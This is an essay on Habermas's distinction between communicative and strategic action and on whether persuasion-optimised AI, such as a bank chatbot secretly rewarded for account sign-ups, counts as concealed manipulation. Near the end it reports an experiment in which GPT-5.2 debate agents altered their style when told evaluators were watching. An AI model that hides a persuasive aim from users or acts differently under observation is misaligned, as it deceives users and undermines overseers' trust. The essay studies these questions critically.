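# Manipulation as concealed strategic action: Habermas's theory of communication and persuasive AI

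## Communicative action, strategic action and the question about AI

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. His main work, the two-volume *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), is about how people act together by talking to one another. Textbooks usually count him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of critical social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, but the label fits loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that he spent only three years at the Frankfurt institute, as Adorno's assistant, and left after Horkheimer had tried to have him dismissed. He was born with a cleft palate and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, thought that his childhood trouble in speaking fluently might partly explain his interest in communication.

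Habermas's theory distinguishes two ways of dealing with another person. In communicative action, one seeks an agreement that the other person may accept or reject for reasons, while in strategic action one tries to get a result out of the other person by whatever influence works. Manipulation, on this account, is strategic action disguised as a sincere attempt to agree. Habermas had human speakers in mind, but companies can now train conversational AI systems for their effect on users, and it is unclear whether his account of manipulation covers that case.

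### Agreement and influence

Most people's plans depend on others helping, or at least not interfering. A woman who wants to move house on Saturday may need her brother's van, but he has his own plans for the day. Habermas treats the coordination of such plans as the basic problem for a theory of social action, and he sees two solutions. She can ask for the van and give her reasons, and he can weigh them and say no. Or she can try to get the van by offering him money, threatening to tell their parents about his debts, or letting him think he will have it back by noon when she knows he won't.

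Habermas calls an interaction communicative action when people coordinate their plans by agreeing on claims that each may accept or reject for reasons. He calls it strategic action when at least one party tries to get a result by influencing what the others believe or do. He adapted the contrast from the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished social relations that hold because people's interests happen to mesh, as in a market, from relations that hold because people recognise a common norm. In Habermas's view, Weber never extended the contrast to the attitudes of the people acting. Habermas does, classifying an action as communicative or strategic by its action orientation, that is, by whether the actor aims at reaching understanding or at success.

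Communicative action can still be self-interested. In *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998), an English collection of his main essays on language, Habermas writes that participants pursue their own goals on condition that they can harmonise their plans within a shared view of the situation (p. 118). The sister still wants the van, but she gives up some of the ways of getting it.

Strategic action also does not have to be selfish, although Habermas often writes as if it did. He describes strategic actors as making egocentric calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics, including Joseph Heath and Uwe Steinhoff, who reply that people can act strategically without acting selfishly, and can cooperate stably while doing so. The critics seem right, but the distinction between communicative and strategic action still holds. A doctor who exaggerates a scan result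 to scare a patient off cigarettes acts strategically for the patient's sake. So if a chatbot talks people into saving more, the fact that saving is good for them does not show whether the action is communicative or strategic.

Habermas also argues, in a 1988 essay, that nobody can intend, with one and the same speech act, both to reach an agreement with someone and to exert a causal influence on that person. He argues this from the point of view of the people in the conversation. If the brother learns that his sister made up the noon return, he will think that she got the van out of him, not that they agreed on a time. Legewie, however, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (a lecture that borrows the title of Habermas's book), treats communicative and strategic action as ideal types that everyday talk mostly blends. Habermas concedes part of this. He allows for strategic elements inside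 a conversation, such as a hint from someone who cannot yet speak plainly, as long as everyone conducts the conversation as a whole with the aim of reaching understanding.

### Three claims in one sentence

Habermas illustrates what the other person accepts or rejects with the example of a professor who asks a student in a seminar, "Please bring me a glass of water." The student can refuse on three grounds. He can object that she has no business treating him like an employee, that she doesn't really want water and only means to show him up in front of the others, or that the nearest tap is too far away for him to be back before the session ends.

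Each refusal challenges one of the validity claims that a speaker implicitly makes: that the act is normatively right, that she is sincere, and that the content is true. Someone making a request asserts nothing but takes facts for granted, here about the tap. Habermas's translators often call sincerity "truthfulness", which is less clear. A speaker is sincere if she means what she says, even if she is wrong.

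According to Habermas, a speaker who raises a validity claim guarantees that she will make good on it if somebody challenges it, which he calls redeeming the claim. She redeems claims to truth and rightness by giving reasons. But no argument can establish that she is sincere, and only conduct consistent with her words can make her sincerity credible. If the professor leaves the water untouched when it arrives and smiles at the back row, further reasons won't show that she meant her request.

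The professor and student both know, without spelling it out, what a seminar is and who may ask what of whom. Habermas calls this shared background of assumptions, norms and skills the lifeworld. The student draws on it for his objections as much as the professor does for her request.

Habermas's count of three validity claims is less secure than he makes it sound. He began with four but dropped intelligibility in 1981, according to the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), *On the Pragmatics of Social Interaction*. Legewie still teaches four. Habermas argues that there are exactly three because a hearer can reject any speech act in these three ways and no others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument question-begging and cites Dorschel, who observes that one can also reject an utterance for its volume or style. The exact count hardly matters for an account of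 manipulation, provided that sincerity is one of the claims.

Habermas connects these claims to a distinction from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) separates three acts within a single utterance. Suppose a woman tells her husband that she has given notice at her firm. She utters a sentence with a certain content. In saying it she also asserts something, where with other words she might have promised or warned; this is the illocutionary act. By saying it she may also frighten him, which is a perlocutionary effect. The husband can tell from her words that she is asserting something, but not whether she wanted to frighten him, and a different husband would have been relieved. Habermas ties communicative action to illocutionary aims, which the words make plain, and concealed strategic action to perlocutionary aims that the speaker hides. He also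 uses the distinction to argue that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones and not the reverse (the parasitism thesis). Critics have attacked both this argument and the way he ties the two kinds of aim to the two kinds of action.

### The tree of social action

In the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas divides social action into communicative and strategic action. He then divides strategic action by whether everyone involved can see that it is strategic. If they can, it is open strategic action. For example, a bank robber who points a gun at the cashier and shouts "Hands up!" is openly threatening a sanction. He makes no claim that the cashier could accept or reject for reasons. Hard bargaining is also open strategic action when the parties declare it.

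Habermas calls strategic action concealed, or "latent", when the actor lets others believe that the conditions of communicative action hold. It takes two forms, depending on what the actor knows. It is manipulation if the actor knows that the other party has a false impression of the exchange. Habermas calls it systematically distorted communication when the actor is also deceived and sincerely believes he is seeking an understanding. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, draws on a 1982 text by Habermas to sum up the difference as one between deception and self-deception. Legewie gives the everyday example of a person who manipulates a partner with the best of intentions and never notices.

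The definition of manipulation does not mention false statements, and a manipulator can use true ones to mislead the other person about what sort of exchange they are having. Habermas's tree of action types sorts actions by the actor's orientation and, at its lowest fork, by what the actor knows. With human beings, one can take for granted that there is someone who has an orientation and knows things.

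### How the theory changed

Habermas worked on this vocabulary for about thirty years, and his definitions changed. In 1968 he contrasted "labour", which aims at technical control, with "interaction", which aims at mutual understanding. In 1970 he published a paper in English on systematically distorted communication. His Gauss Lectures, given at Princeton in February and March 1971, contain the first version of what he called universal pragmatics and later formal pragmatics, the study of the conditions that speakers must presuppose to reach an understanding. An essay on communicative pathology followed in 1974 and "What Is Universal Pragmatics?" in 1976. His 1981 book combined these ideas and tied them to a theory of modern society. After that he lost interest in distorted communication. Gross regards this as a loss, since people who deceive themselves in this way cannot see the obstacle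 they face.

Habermas later revised his account of what counts as communicative action. One formula in the 1981 book requires all participants to pursue only illocutionary aims. Read strictly, this leaves hardly any communicative action, because nearly everyone who asks for something also wants something to come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the 1986 wording, which allows participants further goals as long as they pursue their illocutionary aims without reservation and reach the further goals through the agreement. In 1988 Habermas classified the effects of speech acts more finely and set apart those that a speaker could not bring about if he declared them at the outset. In a 1996 essay he distinguished weak communicative action, in which the reasons people exchange inform them about how things are, from a strong kind, in which they also appeal to shared norms. Habermas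 died on 14 March 2026 (Moulson, 2026, *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*).

### A bank's savings adviser

To build a conversational AI model, developers first pretrain a large neural network on enormous quantities of text, adjusting it to better predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then tune it by reward. The model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers choose what the score measures, such as whether a rater judged the answer correct or whether the user went on to buy something. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system in front of users, then sets its purpose, usually with written instructions that the users never see. A system is persuasion-optimised if its developers or deployer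 have trained, selected or instructed it to produce a measured change in what users believe or do.

Now suppose that a bank offers its customers a chat adviser on savings accounts. A customer has 8,000 euros sitting in a current account and asks what she should do with the money. The bank could have built the adviser in three ways:

- Version A: the developers rewarded the model for accurate answers to customers' questions.
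- Version B: the developers rewarded the model when customers signed up for an account, and the bank presents it as "your savings adviser".
- Version C: this is version B with its aim declared. A notice at the top of the chat tells customers that the bank trained the assistant to get them to open accounts.

All three might produce the same sentence: "You would do better with our two-year fixed account." The customer can challenge it just as the student challenged the professor. She can object that another bank pays a higher rate, or that an adviser should not recommend locking the money away without asking whether she has debts. She can also question whether the sentence is advice at all, or whether it is on her screen because similar sentences have led to sign-ups.

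The bank still hopes to profit from version A, since well-advised customers tend to stay. Under the 1986 wording, that doesn't count against version A, just as wanting the van didn't count against the sister. Version C resembles open strategic action, at least for customers who read the notice and understand it. Version B looks at first sight like a textbook case of concealed strategic action, because the customer thinks she is getting advice but sign-ups shaped the answers.

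It is harder to say who is doing the concealing. The bank's managers know what they had the developers reward, but they never speak to the customer. The model generates every word she reads, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model is oriented towards anything, let alone knows that it is misleading someone. Every sentence in the chat may be true. One could classify version B as manipulation or as systematically distorted communication, or leave the model off the tree and place only the bank on it. One could also doubt that the tree really distinguishes version B from any competent human salesman. Does version B manipulate its customers in Habermas's sense?

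## Habermas's account of manipulation

Whether version B manipulates its customers depends on what manipulation requires. Habermas explained this most clearly in his 1988 essay "Actions, Speech Acts, Linguistically Mediated Interactions, and the Lifeworld", using an example involving only people. In 1981 he had derived his account from Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts and perlocutionary effects, but he later corrected that derivation. By 1988 he used a simpler test, which was whether the speaker could admit to wanting a certain effect and still get it.

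### The money and the burglary

A man, S, asks a woman, H, to give some money to a third person, Y. H understands the request, agrees, and gives Y the money, which pleases Y's wife. But S wants Y to use the money to prepare a burglary, and he keeps this from H because he assumes she would not approve.

Habermas counts the request as successful once H understands it and agrees to it. He then sorts the later effects into three classes (p. 223). The handover of the money follows from the meaning of what S said, since anyone who accepts a request to give Y money has taken on the task of giving it. The wife's pleasure does not follow from the meaning, since another wife might have been annoyed that her husband was taking money from friends. But S could have said openly that the money would please her, and H would still have paid. The burglary does not follow from the meaning either, and S has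 to keep it hidden, because H would have kept her money if he had announced it at the start.

So a speaker can want more than their words express without manipulating anyone. A greengrocer who tells a customer that the pears are ripe wants to sell them. The customer knows this and buys them anyway, so the sale is the same kind of effect as the wife's pleasure.

The same essay helps explain why S can hide his aim behind a plain request. Habermas imagines seeing a friend run past on the other side of the road. An onlooker can tell that she is hurrying, but she might be late for a train or fleeing from someone. By contrast, anyone who understands a request knows that the speaker is making one. Because H understands what S is doing when he speaks, she can easily suppose that she knows all she needs to know.

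### The conditions of manipulation

The example yields three conditions:

1. The speaker wants a result that goes beyond the hearer's agreement.
2. He can get it only if the hearer takes the exchange to be communicative, that is, a sincere attempt to agree.
3. The result would fail if the hearer knew that he was after it.

He must also know that the hearer has a false impression of the exchange. Otherwise Habermas would call it systematically distorted communication.

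Read strictly, these conditions also apply to surprise parties. Suppose a woman asks her friend to come round at eight, and thirty people are hiding in the kitchen. She wants more than a yes to the invitation, her plan depends on the friend taking it at face value, and it would fail if the friend knew. Few people would call this manipulation. The burglary example differs because S assumes that H would not approve. The friend would still come if she knew about the party, though the surprise would be spoiled, whereas knowing about the burglary would change H's answer. In a note to a 1986 essay, Habermas makes a similar distinction between someone whose aim goes unstated because of the circumstances and someone who deliberately hides an aim because he could not declare it (p. 213). The third condition should therefore say that the plan would fail because a hearer who knew the aim would refuse.

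S might also be wrong about H. Perhaps she dislikes the people Y plans to rob and would have given the money even if she had known. Then S could have told her everything, and he is wrong to believe that the third condition holds. Habermas does not discuss this variant, but he classifies actions by the actor's orientation, which suggests that S's expectation should decide the matter. S set out to get the money by hiding the plan from H, even though he turned out not to need to.

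### Manipulation without a lie

S asks H to give Y some money. He says nothing false, and he does want her to do it. Habermas lists the grounds on which H could reject the request: S has no right to ask this of her, he is joking, or she won't be meeting Y. Suppose that H is an old friend of Y's, that S is serious, and that H will see Y that evening. Then all three objections fail and the request looks valid, but S is still manipulating her.

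Habermas locates the fault in a "reservation". In communicative action people pursue agreement without reservation, but S only professes to do so, because he wants H's agreement only as long as it leads to the burglary. This would show if H said she would rather buy Y's groceries than give him cash. Someone who simply wanted to help Y would probably be content, but S would have to find a reason why it must be cash.

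One can also connect the fault with validity claims, though this goes a little beyond what Habermas writes about the example. A speaker who raises a claim guarantees that he could make good on it if challenged. If H asked what Y needs the money for, S would have to lie, change the subject or lose the money. S has therefore given a guarantee he cannot honour, and he relies on H not to challenge him. The 1982 wording that Gross quotes fits this reading, since it describes the manipulator as having "apparently accepted" the conditions of communicative action. Because S appears to accept them, H has no reason to check whether he really does.

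Manipulation therefore includes more than lying. One of Habermas's examples from 1981 is a host who tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure (p. 128). The story may be entirely true, though a lie can serve the same purpose. In 1986 Habermas mentions that a speaker can achieve a strategic effect either by leaving the aim undeclared or by using deceptive speech acts that only appear valid (p. 202). Checking a speaker's statements for accuracy would catch many manipulators who lie, but it would miss S and a host whose story is true.

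H can have a complaint against S without thinking of him as a friend or sharing his view of what friends owe each other. In the weak communicative action that Habermas describes in his 1996 essay, people do not appeal to shared norms, but they still expect each other to give up all intention to deceive. S therefore cannot answer the complaint by saying that he and H owed each other nothing.

### Why S and H have not agreed

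H freely said yes, but Habermas denies that she and S reached an agreement. In his view, agreement rests on a shared conviction, which each side holds because it finds the other's claims acceptable. Whatever visibly comes about through reward, threat, suggestion or deception "cannot count intersubjectively as an agreement" (p. 222). The word "visibly" matters because, until H finds out what S was doing, she will sincerely say that they agreed. S could not sincerely say so even at the time, because only H was trying to reach an agreement.

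This rests on Habermas's thesis that one speech act cannot aim at both agreement and causal influence. He argues for it by comparing speech with ordinary purposive activity, such as cooking. One can describe an enjoyable meal without saying how the cook produced it. She brings it about through her own actions, and the result is a state of the world like any other. Habermas argues that agreement differs in all these respects. One cannot explain it without referring to language and to claims that people accept. The speaker cannot produce it alone, because it needs the hearer's free assent, so he cannot credit himself with it as the cook can with her meal. And while two people are trying to agree, each addresses the other as someone who can answer back, whereas S treats H more like an ingredient.

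Habermas can accept the objection that good reasons also have effects. When a teacher proves a theorem, the proof changes what the students believe, as she intended. Habermas is describing how the participants can understand what they are doing, and an outside observer may well describe the same lesson in terms of causes. The teacher hopes to convince the students, but she lets them judge each step. If a student finds a gap in the proof, the teacher has to close it, whereas S would have to cover up the gap in his story if H found it.

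The thesis still has a weakness, because Habermas gives no rule for telling one level of action from another. In the 1986 note he says that the two orientations exclude each other only at "one and the same level". People who sign a contract may pursue opposed interests while agreeing on the law that governs it. He also allows for mixed cases, such as a politician's rhetoric, which one cannot analyse point by point as concealed strategic action. A defender of S could therefore say that S communicates at the level of the request and acts strategically only at the level of the plan. This defence is weak, because the plan determines what S may tell H while making the request. With the politician, it is much harder to say whether an aim at one level has come to control what he says at another.

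Habermas writes that concealed strategic action fails as soon as the hearer finds out that the other party has only apparently stopped pursuing his own success (p. 224), so S's method works only while H doesn't find out. When an unintended effect of ordinary speakers' words begins to look intended, they explain, deny and if necessary apologise, because otherwise the others will feel deceived and start acting strategically themselves. S has no such misunderstanding to clear up, because he did intend the effect. He could threaten to tell the police about H's part in the affair, but then he would be acting strategically openly.

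If H discovers the plan only a week later, S has still got the burglary he wanted, but H, like the brother with the van, will no longer say that the two of them had an agreement.

### Hidden influence, trickery and carelessness

Other philosophers have defined manipulation without Habermas's theory of communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of their accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Three recent accounts lead to the same conclusion as Habermas's about the burglary as he describes it, but each leads to a different conclusion from his if the story changes slightly.

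Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. H knows that S is trying to influence her, since he has just asked her for money, but she doesn't know his purpose. Their account therefore covers the case only if an influence counts as hidden when its purpose is hidden. Radim Belohrad's account fits better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Habermas's account is closest to Belohrad's, but Habermas also explains that the pretense works because H takes the request as an attempt to reach agreement.

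Now suppose that H guesses the plan and refuses to pay. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, reads Susser and colleagues as saying that influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, so S has only attempted it. Klenk objects that this makes the nature of S's act depend on H's alertness. It also suggests that targets who could have seen through the scheme have failed in a duty to prevent it. This objection has less force against Habermas, because S has the same orientation whether or not H catches him. But Habermas's wording is careless. He describes the manipulator as someone who "deceives" others, and S hasn't deceived H if she wasn't fooled. It seems best to read Habermas as defining an act that still counts as manipulation when it fails. Klenk concedes that defining manipulation by attempted concealment would avoid the objection.

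The trickery account comes from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away, or further away, from its ideal setting. Leaving something out can be enough, as in Noggle's case of a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the donations go on overheads, including large salaries for its administrators and fund-raisers. S withholds a relevant fact in much the same way.

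For Noggle, however, the ideal settings are those that the influencer believes in, because he wants a manipulator, like a liar, to be able to tell what he is doing. Suppose S regards H's scruples about burglary as silly and thinks that a sensible person would give no weight to what Y does with the money. As long as S does not try to give H a false belief about the money's purpose, he is not moving her away from what he takes to be ideal, so on Noggle's definition he is not manipulating her. Noggle accepts results of this kind. He argues that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears does not manipulate, although he does wrong in other ways. Habermas would still call S a manipulator, because S knows that H would refuse if he told her what the money was for. This seems the better verdict, since S's low opinion of H's scruples does not give him the right to decide for her that they don't count.

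Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it shows the target any reasons there may be for doing so. As Klenk explains it, the typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed those reasons. If S asked H for the money simply because she tends to say yes, he was careless in this sense.

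But suppose that H says yes only when she sees a good reason, and that she owes Y 200 euros. S reminds her of the debt, and does so only because it gives her a real reason to pay. Taken literally, Klenk's definition implies that S is no longer careless and so no longer manipulates H. On Habermas's account S still manipulates her, because she would keep the money if she knew about the burglary. S used the debt to get H to finance a crime, and she would surely feel that he had used her, although one might defend Klenk's verdict on the grounds that she only paid what she owed. A definition based only on whether the speaker cares to show the hearer reasons will exclude manipulators who choose their reasons well.

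None of this settles when manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates that question from what manipulation is, using the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If he does it by pretending that he only wants to talk things over, he meets Habermas's conditions as fully as S does, but he may still be right to do it. Klenk also keeps moral condemnation out of his definition, partly because parents often influence small children without trying to show them reasons, which he suspects is often permissible.

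### A guilt trip in plain view

Habermas has the most trouble with cases in which nobody hides anything. Klenk takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. Janice cancels the trip. In a note, Klenk adds an even more awkward version in which Janice knows exactly why Mike keeps saying this but cancels anyway.

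Many people would say that Mike manipulated his daughter, even though she knew what he wanted and could see how he was trying to get it. Klenk concludes that manipulation does not have to be hidden. Another example is a worker who, to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion, openly tempts her to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds nagging and peer pressure, which the target can hardly fail to notice. If these are all cases of manipulation, Habermas's third condition is wrong, because they work even when the target knows the aim.

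A Habermasian can reply that "guilt trip" covers several things. Mike may simply be making a moral reproach. In that case, he believes that Janice owes her parents some consideration, says so, and would listen if she told him that their fear is exaggerated and that she is a grown woman. In the 1996 essay, Habermas notes that reproaches can appeal to shared norms, and that the other person can then reject them for reasons (p. 331). A reproach of this kind is communicative action, even if it makes the weekend unpleasant. Mike would not be manipulating Janice under Noggle's 1996 definition either, since he tries to produce only as much guilt as he thinks appropriate.

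Mike may be hiding something after all, though his open wish to keep Janice at home makes it easy to miss. She knows that he wants her to stay, but she may not know that he is barely worried and is exaggerating his fear because it works. She would then be responding to an insincere expression of fear. If she would have gone to New York had she known this, Mike meets all of Habermas's conditions.

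In the remaining version, from Klenk's note, Janice sees through Mike's performance and gives in because she cannot bear another day of it. The Habermasian must say that Mike is not manipulating her, because he is pressuring her openly. His conduct is open strategic action, like a threat. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat visible guilt trips similarly. In their view, the target either could not resist and was coerced, or could have resisted and was moved by bad reasons.

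This reply is consistent, but it makes Habermas's "manipulation" a technical term that covers only part of what English speakers mean by the word. It leaves out sulking, nagging and much emotional blackmail. Other philosophers have tried to account for the whole everyday concept. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, now argues that pressure and trickery both work by getting people to make a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement. Janice makes this mistake if she still thinks that she should go to New York but cancels only to stop the nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether all manipulative pressure works like this. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia also discusses, denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation, and he treats it as a cluster of features that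 come in degrees.

Habermas's definition can leave out some everyday uses of "manipulation" because he is concerned with how communication goes wrong. Leaving out open pressure does not excuse it. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk cites, is not reassured that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. But open pressure, unlike concealment, leaves its target able to object. Janice can tell her father to stop trying to make her feel guilty, and then they can argue about whether he is being fair. H cannot make that kind of complaint to S, because as far as she knows he has only asked her to help a friend.

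## The case that persuasion-optimised AI is a concealed strategic actor

The customer who chats with version B of the bank's savings adviser is in much the same position as H. She doesn't know that sign-ups shaped its answers, so she cannot complain about it. The likeness suggests an argument about persuasion-optimised systems in general:

1. Developers or deployers select the system's replies for their effect on the user.
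2. The replies take the form of sincere conversation.
3. They have their effect only because the user takes that form at face value.
4. The interaction therefore has the structure of concealed strategic action.

The developers of version B selected answers for their effect when they rewarded sign-ups, and nobody had to know why an answer worked. If the bank had instead instructed a ready-made model to win sign-ups, nobody would have selected individual replies, but the instruction would have steered the replies towards the same result.

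The replies also look like conversation. The adviser generates phrases such as "I'd suggest", quotes a rate and responds to objections, and the customer can dispute what she reads on all three of Habermas's grounds. A supermarket that puts sweets next to the till also influences its customers, but makes no claim they could dispute.

The argument depends mainly on the empirical premise that the effect requires the user's misunderstanding. Some customers would open the two-year account even if they knew about the training, because they have compared rates and the account suits them. For them, the sign-up resembles the greengrocer's sale of pears. Others would have tried another bank first if they had known. The bank could estimate how many customers are in this second group by showing version C's notice to a random half of its customers and comparing sign-ups, provided that people read the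 notice. If the notice made no difference, the argument would fail for this bank.

The argument also fails where users supply the persuasive aim themselves. *Behavior change beyond intervention* recounts that B. J. Fogg, who coined the term "persuasive technology", classified the intent behind such technology by whether it came from the designer or organisation, the environment, or the individual user. Someone who sets up a chatbot to nag her into saving money knows that this is its purpose.

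Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion leaves open who the strategic actor is. It could be the AI system itself (the system version) or the bank, acting through the system much as it might act through a letter (the deployer version).

### Structure and attitude in Habermas's 1986 reply

The system version applies Habermas's distinction to something that may have no attitudes. His 1986 reply to critics seems to permit this, since he writes there that communicative and strategic action "do not differ primarily in terms of the attitudes of the ..." but in their structure (p. 204). If so, one could classify the savings chat by how the bank set it up, without asking what attitudes, if any, the model has. Two pages later, though, Habermas writes that a sociological observer can tell the two types of action apart by the actors' attitudes (p. 206).

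These remarks are more compatible than they seem. In the passage between them, Habermas explains that using language to reach an understanding puts people under constraints that compel them to adopt what he calls a performative attitude, that of addressing someone who can answer back (p. 205). Because the structure produces the attitudes, an observer can infer the structure from them. Similarly, an onlooker can tell a chess lesson from a match by how the players treat each other's blunders, although the arrangement between the players is what makes it a lesson.

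On this reading, however, the structure consists of constraints on actors who have attitudes, and it is unclear what would be left of it if the actors had none. Habermas also reminds his critics that both models of action assume actors who can set goals and want to carry out their own plans (p. 203). Some of those critics suspected him of sorting actions into altruistic and egoistic ones (p. 207). Stressing structure helps him answer that charge, but it gives him no reason to include actors without attitudes.

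A defender of the system version can find a better argument on the same pages. Habermas describes communicative action as having a richer structure than strategic action, and he notes that game theory has produced models of strategic action (p. 205). So a machine that could never take part in communicative action might still be capable of strategic action. But Habermas's strategic actors also have freedom of choice and must attribute their successes and failures to themselves (p. 204). It is hard to say what it would mean for the savings model to attribute a lost sign-up to itself. Philosophers who deny that language models act at all will think the question makes no sense.

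Habermas's text therefore doesn't support the system version as it stands. One would have to extend his concept by keeping its structure but no longer requiring the attitudes.

Some AI researchers have already done something similar with deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one approach that leaves beliefs and intentions out of the definition and counts any case where a system's outputs are false or lead to false beliefs. That would cover version B, whose customers wrongly believe they are getting disinterested advice. But it would also cover version A whenever its interest rates were out of date, and a concept of strategic action has to separate the two versions.

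Other definitions do separate them, but each has a drawback. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) report one by Park and colleagues, on which AI deception induces false beliefs systematically and "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Sign-ups are such an outcome, but "pursuit" again raises the question of who is pursuing it. El-Sayed and Brown also report that Carroll and colleagues characterise AI manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Version B has an incentive, since the developers rewarded sign-ups, and it is covert. Whether it harms the customer depends on what other banks offer. To meet the remaining criterion, a defender of the system version has to let the incentive substitute for intent.

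### An experiment with watched agents

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, extend Habermas's concept of strategic action and offer experimental evidence. They define "functional strategic action" as behaviour with the same structure as strategic action, in that the speaker fits the form of a message to how it expects the message to be received. This behaviour does not require the subjective states that Habermas presupposes in human actors.

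Covas and Hidalgo Toledo ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exchanged messages over ten rounds. The debates differed only in what the agents' instructions said about who was watching. There were five versions of this notice, each used in 20 debates. The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and the researchers calculated how much it rose between the first round and the last.

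| Notice in the agents' instructions | Mean rise in type-token ratio | Mean message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without mention of a university | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating it, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring it | 20.6% | 1,198 |
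| University researchers are the audience but are not monitoring it | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The notices had a statistically significant overall effect on vocabulary (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = .031). If they made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large in about three experiments in a hundred. But after Covas and Hidalgo Toledo corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was between the condition with researchers as evaluators and the one with researchers merely as an audience (p = .034). There was no significant difference between agents under observation and agents told that nobody was watching, which is the comparison the paper's title suggests.

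The effect on message length was statistically much clearer (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < .001) but small, with messages for an audience about 3 per cent longer than the rest. Emotional tone did not differ. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the messages closely and found much the same philosophical positions throughout, set out in numbered points and bold headings when the models were observed and in looser first-person prose when they were not.

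They also compared two runs of four of the conditions. In three of the four, the mean rise in vocabulary diversity agreed to a tenth of a percentage point. Such close agreement is odd, and less reassuring than it looks, because with 20 debates per condition and so much variation between debates, chance alone should usually separate two independent means by a point or two.

Even if the vocabulary effect is real, it doesn't show an orientation to success, because the experiment gave the agents nobody to persuade and no result that richer vocabulary would have achieved. People who are sincerely trying to reach an understanding also adapt their language to the occasion. A professor speaks more formally in a public lecture than in her seminar, and she may be sincere in both. The shift may also come from training data, if people write more formally when they expect an evaluation. Covas and Hidalgo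 Toledo mention this possibility but do not settle on a mechanism.

Better evidence would come from a test that holds the goal fixed and checks whether the means change. Suppose that version B stresses interest to customers who ask about returns, stresses safety to customers who sound anxious, and mentions the penalty for early withdrawal to either group only if asked. This behaviour would at least resemble pursuing a goal. Experiments on models trained to persuade come closer to testing for it than a debate about consciousness does.

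Covas and Hidalgo Toledo trace the model's behaviour to the people who choose the data, set the rewards and deploy the system, and want to hold those people accountable. They do not claim that the model has a will of its own. Their view of responsibility is close to the deployer version.

### Design rules from validity claims

Andreas Spahn, a philosopher of technology at Eindhoven, was thinking of dashboards and electricity meters when he applied Habermas to persuasive machines. His main paper on the subject is "And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?" (2012). Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen?*, gives a short German version of the argument. He argues that persuasive technology is a form of communication because it conveys messages to its users. Since all communication presupposes validity claims, he concludes that designers have to respect those claims. Spahn derives a rule from each of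 the four claims in Habermas's older list.

One of Spahn's examples is a Honda hybrid whose speedometer glows green when the driver saves fuel and turns bluish when she accelerates hard. The claim to intelligibility requires that she can grasp the signal at a glance, though a brief signal may be less precise. The claim to truth requires an electricity meter to display the real consumption and cost, even if exaggerated figures would make people save more. Spahn notes that users can check a number more easily than a cartoon figure's "Super!", because somebody has to decide what counts as super.

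On the sincerity claim, Spahn asks whether a machine can be sincere. He thinks it most plausible to look at the intentions of the designer, the manufacturer or whoever uses the technology to persuade, and in a note he rejects the idea that artefacts have intentions or agency. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion serves their interests. The last claim, appropriateness, raises the question of whether to persuade people, leave them alone or compel them. Spahn concedes that speech-act theory cannot answer this without further ethical principles.

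Spahn's derivation uses "communication" very broadly, for any transfer of meaning by symbols, and he leaves open whether the word is only a metaphor when he applies it to machines. *Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?*, a 2014 response to this approach, argues that discourse ethics suits only a few persuasive strategies, because most persuasive technology offers its users no reasons or arguments. Discourse ethics is the moral theory that Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel based on the presuppositions of argument. The objection seems right about the speedometer, which a driver cannot ask to justify its colour. It is much weaker for a savings adviser that can generate a reason whenever the customer asks for one, so Spahn's rules fit chatbots better than the devices he wrote them for.

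Spahn's sincerity rule needs correcting, because sincerity in Habermas's sense doesn't depend on whether the hearer benefits. Suppose a bank secretly trained its adviser to talk customers into saving for their old age, purely for their own good. Spahn's rule might allow this, but the bank would still be relying on customers to mistake a campaign for advice. A rule closer to Habermas would forbid deployers to rely on that mistake, even when they mean well.

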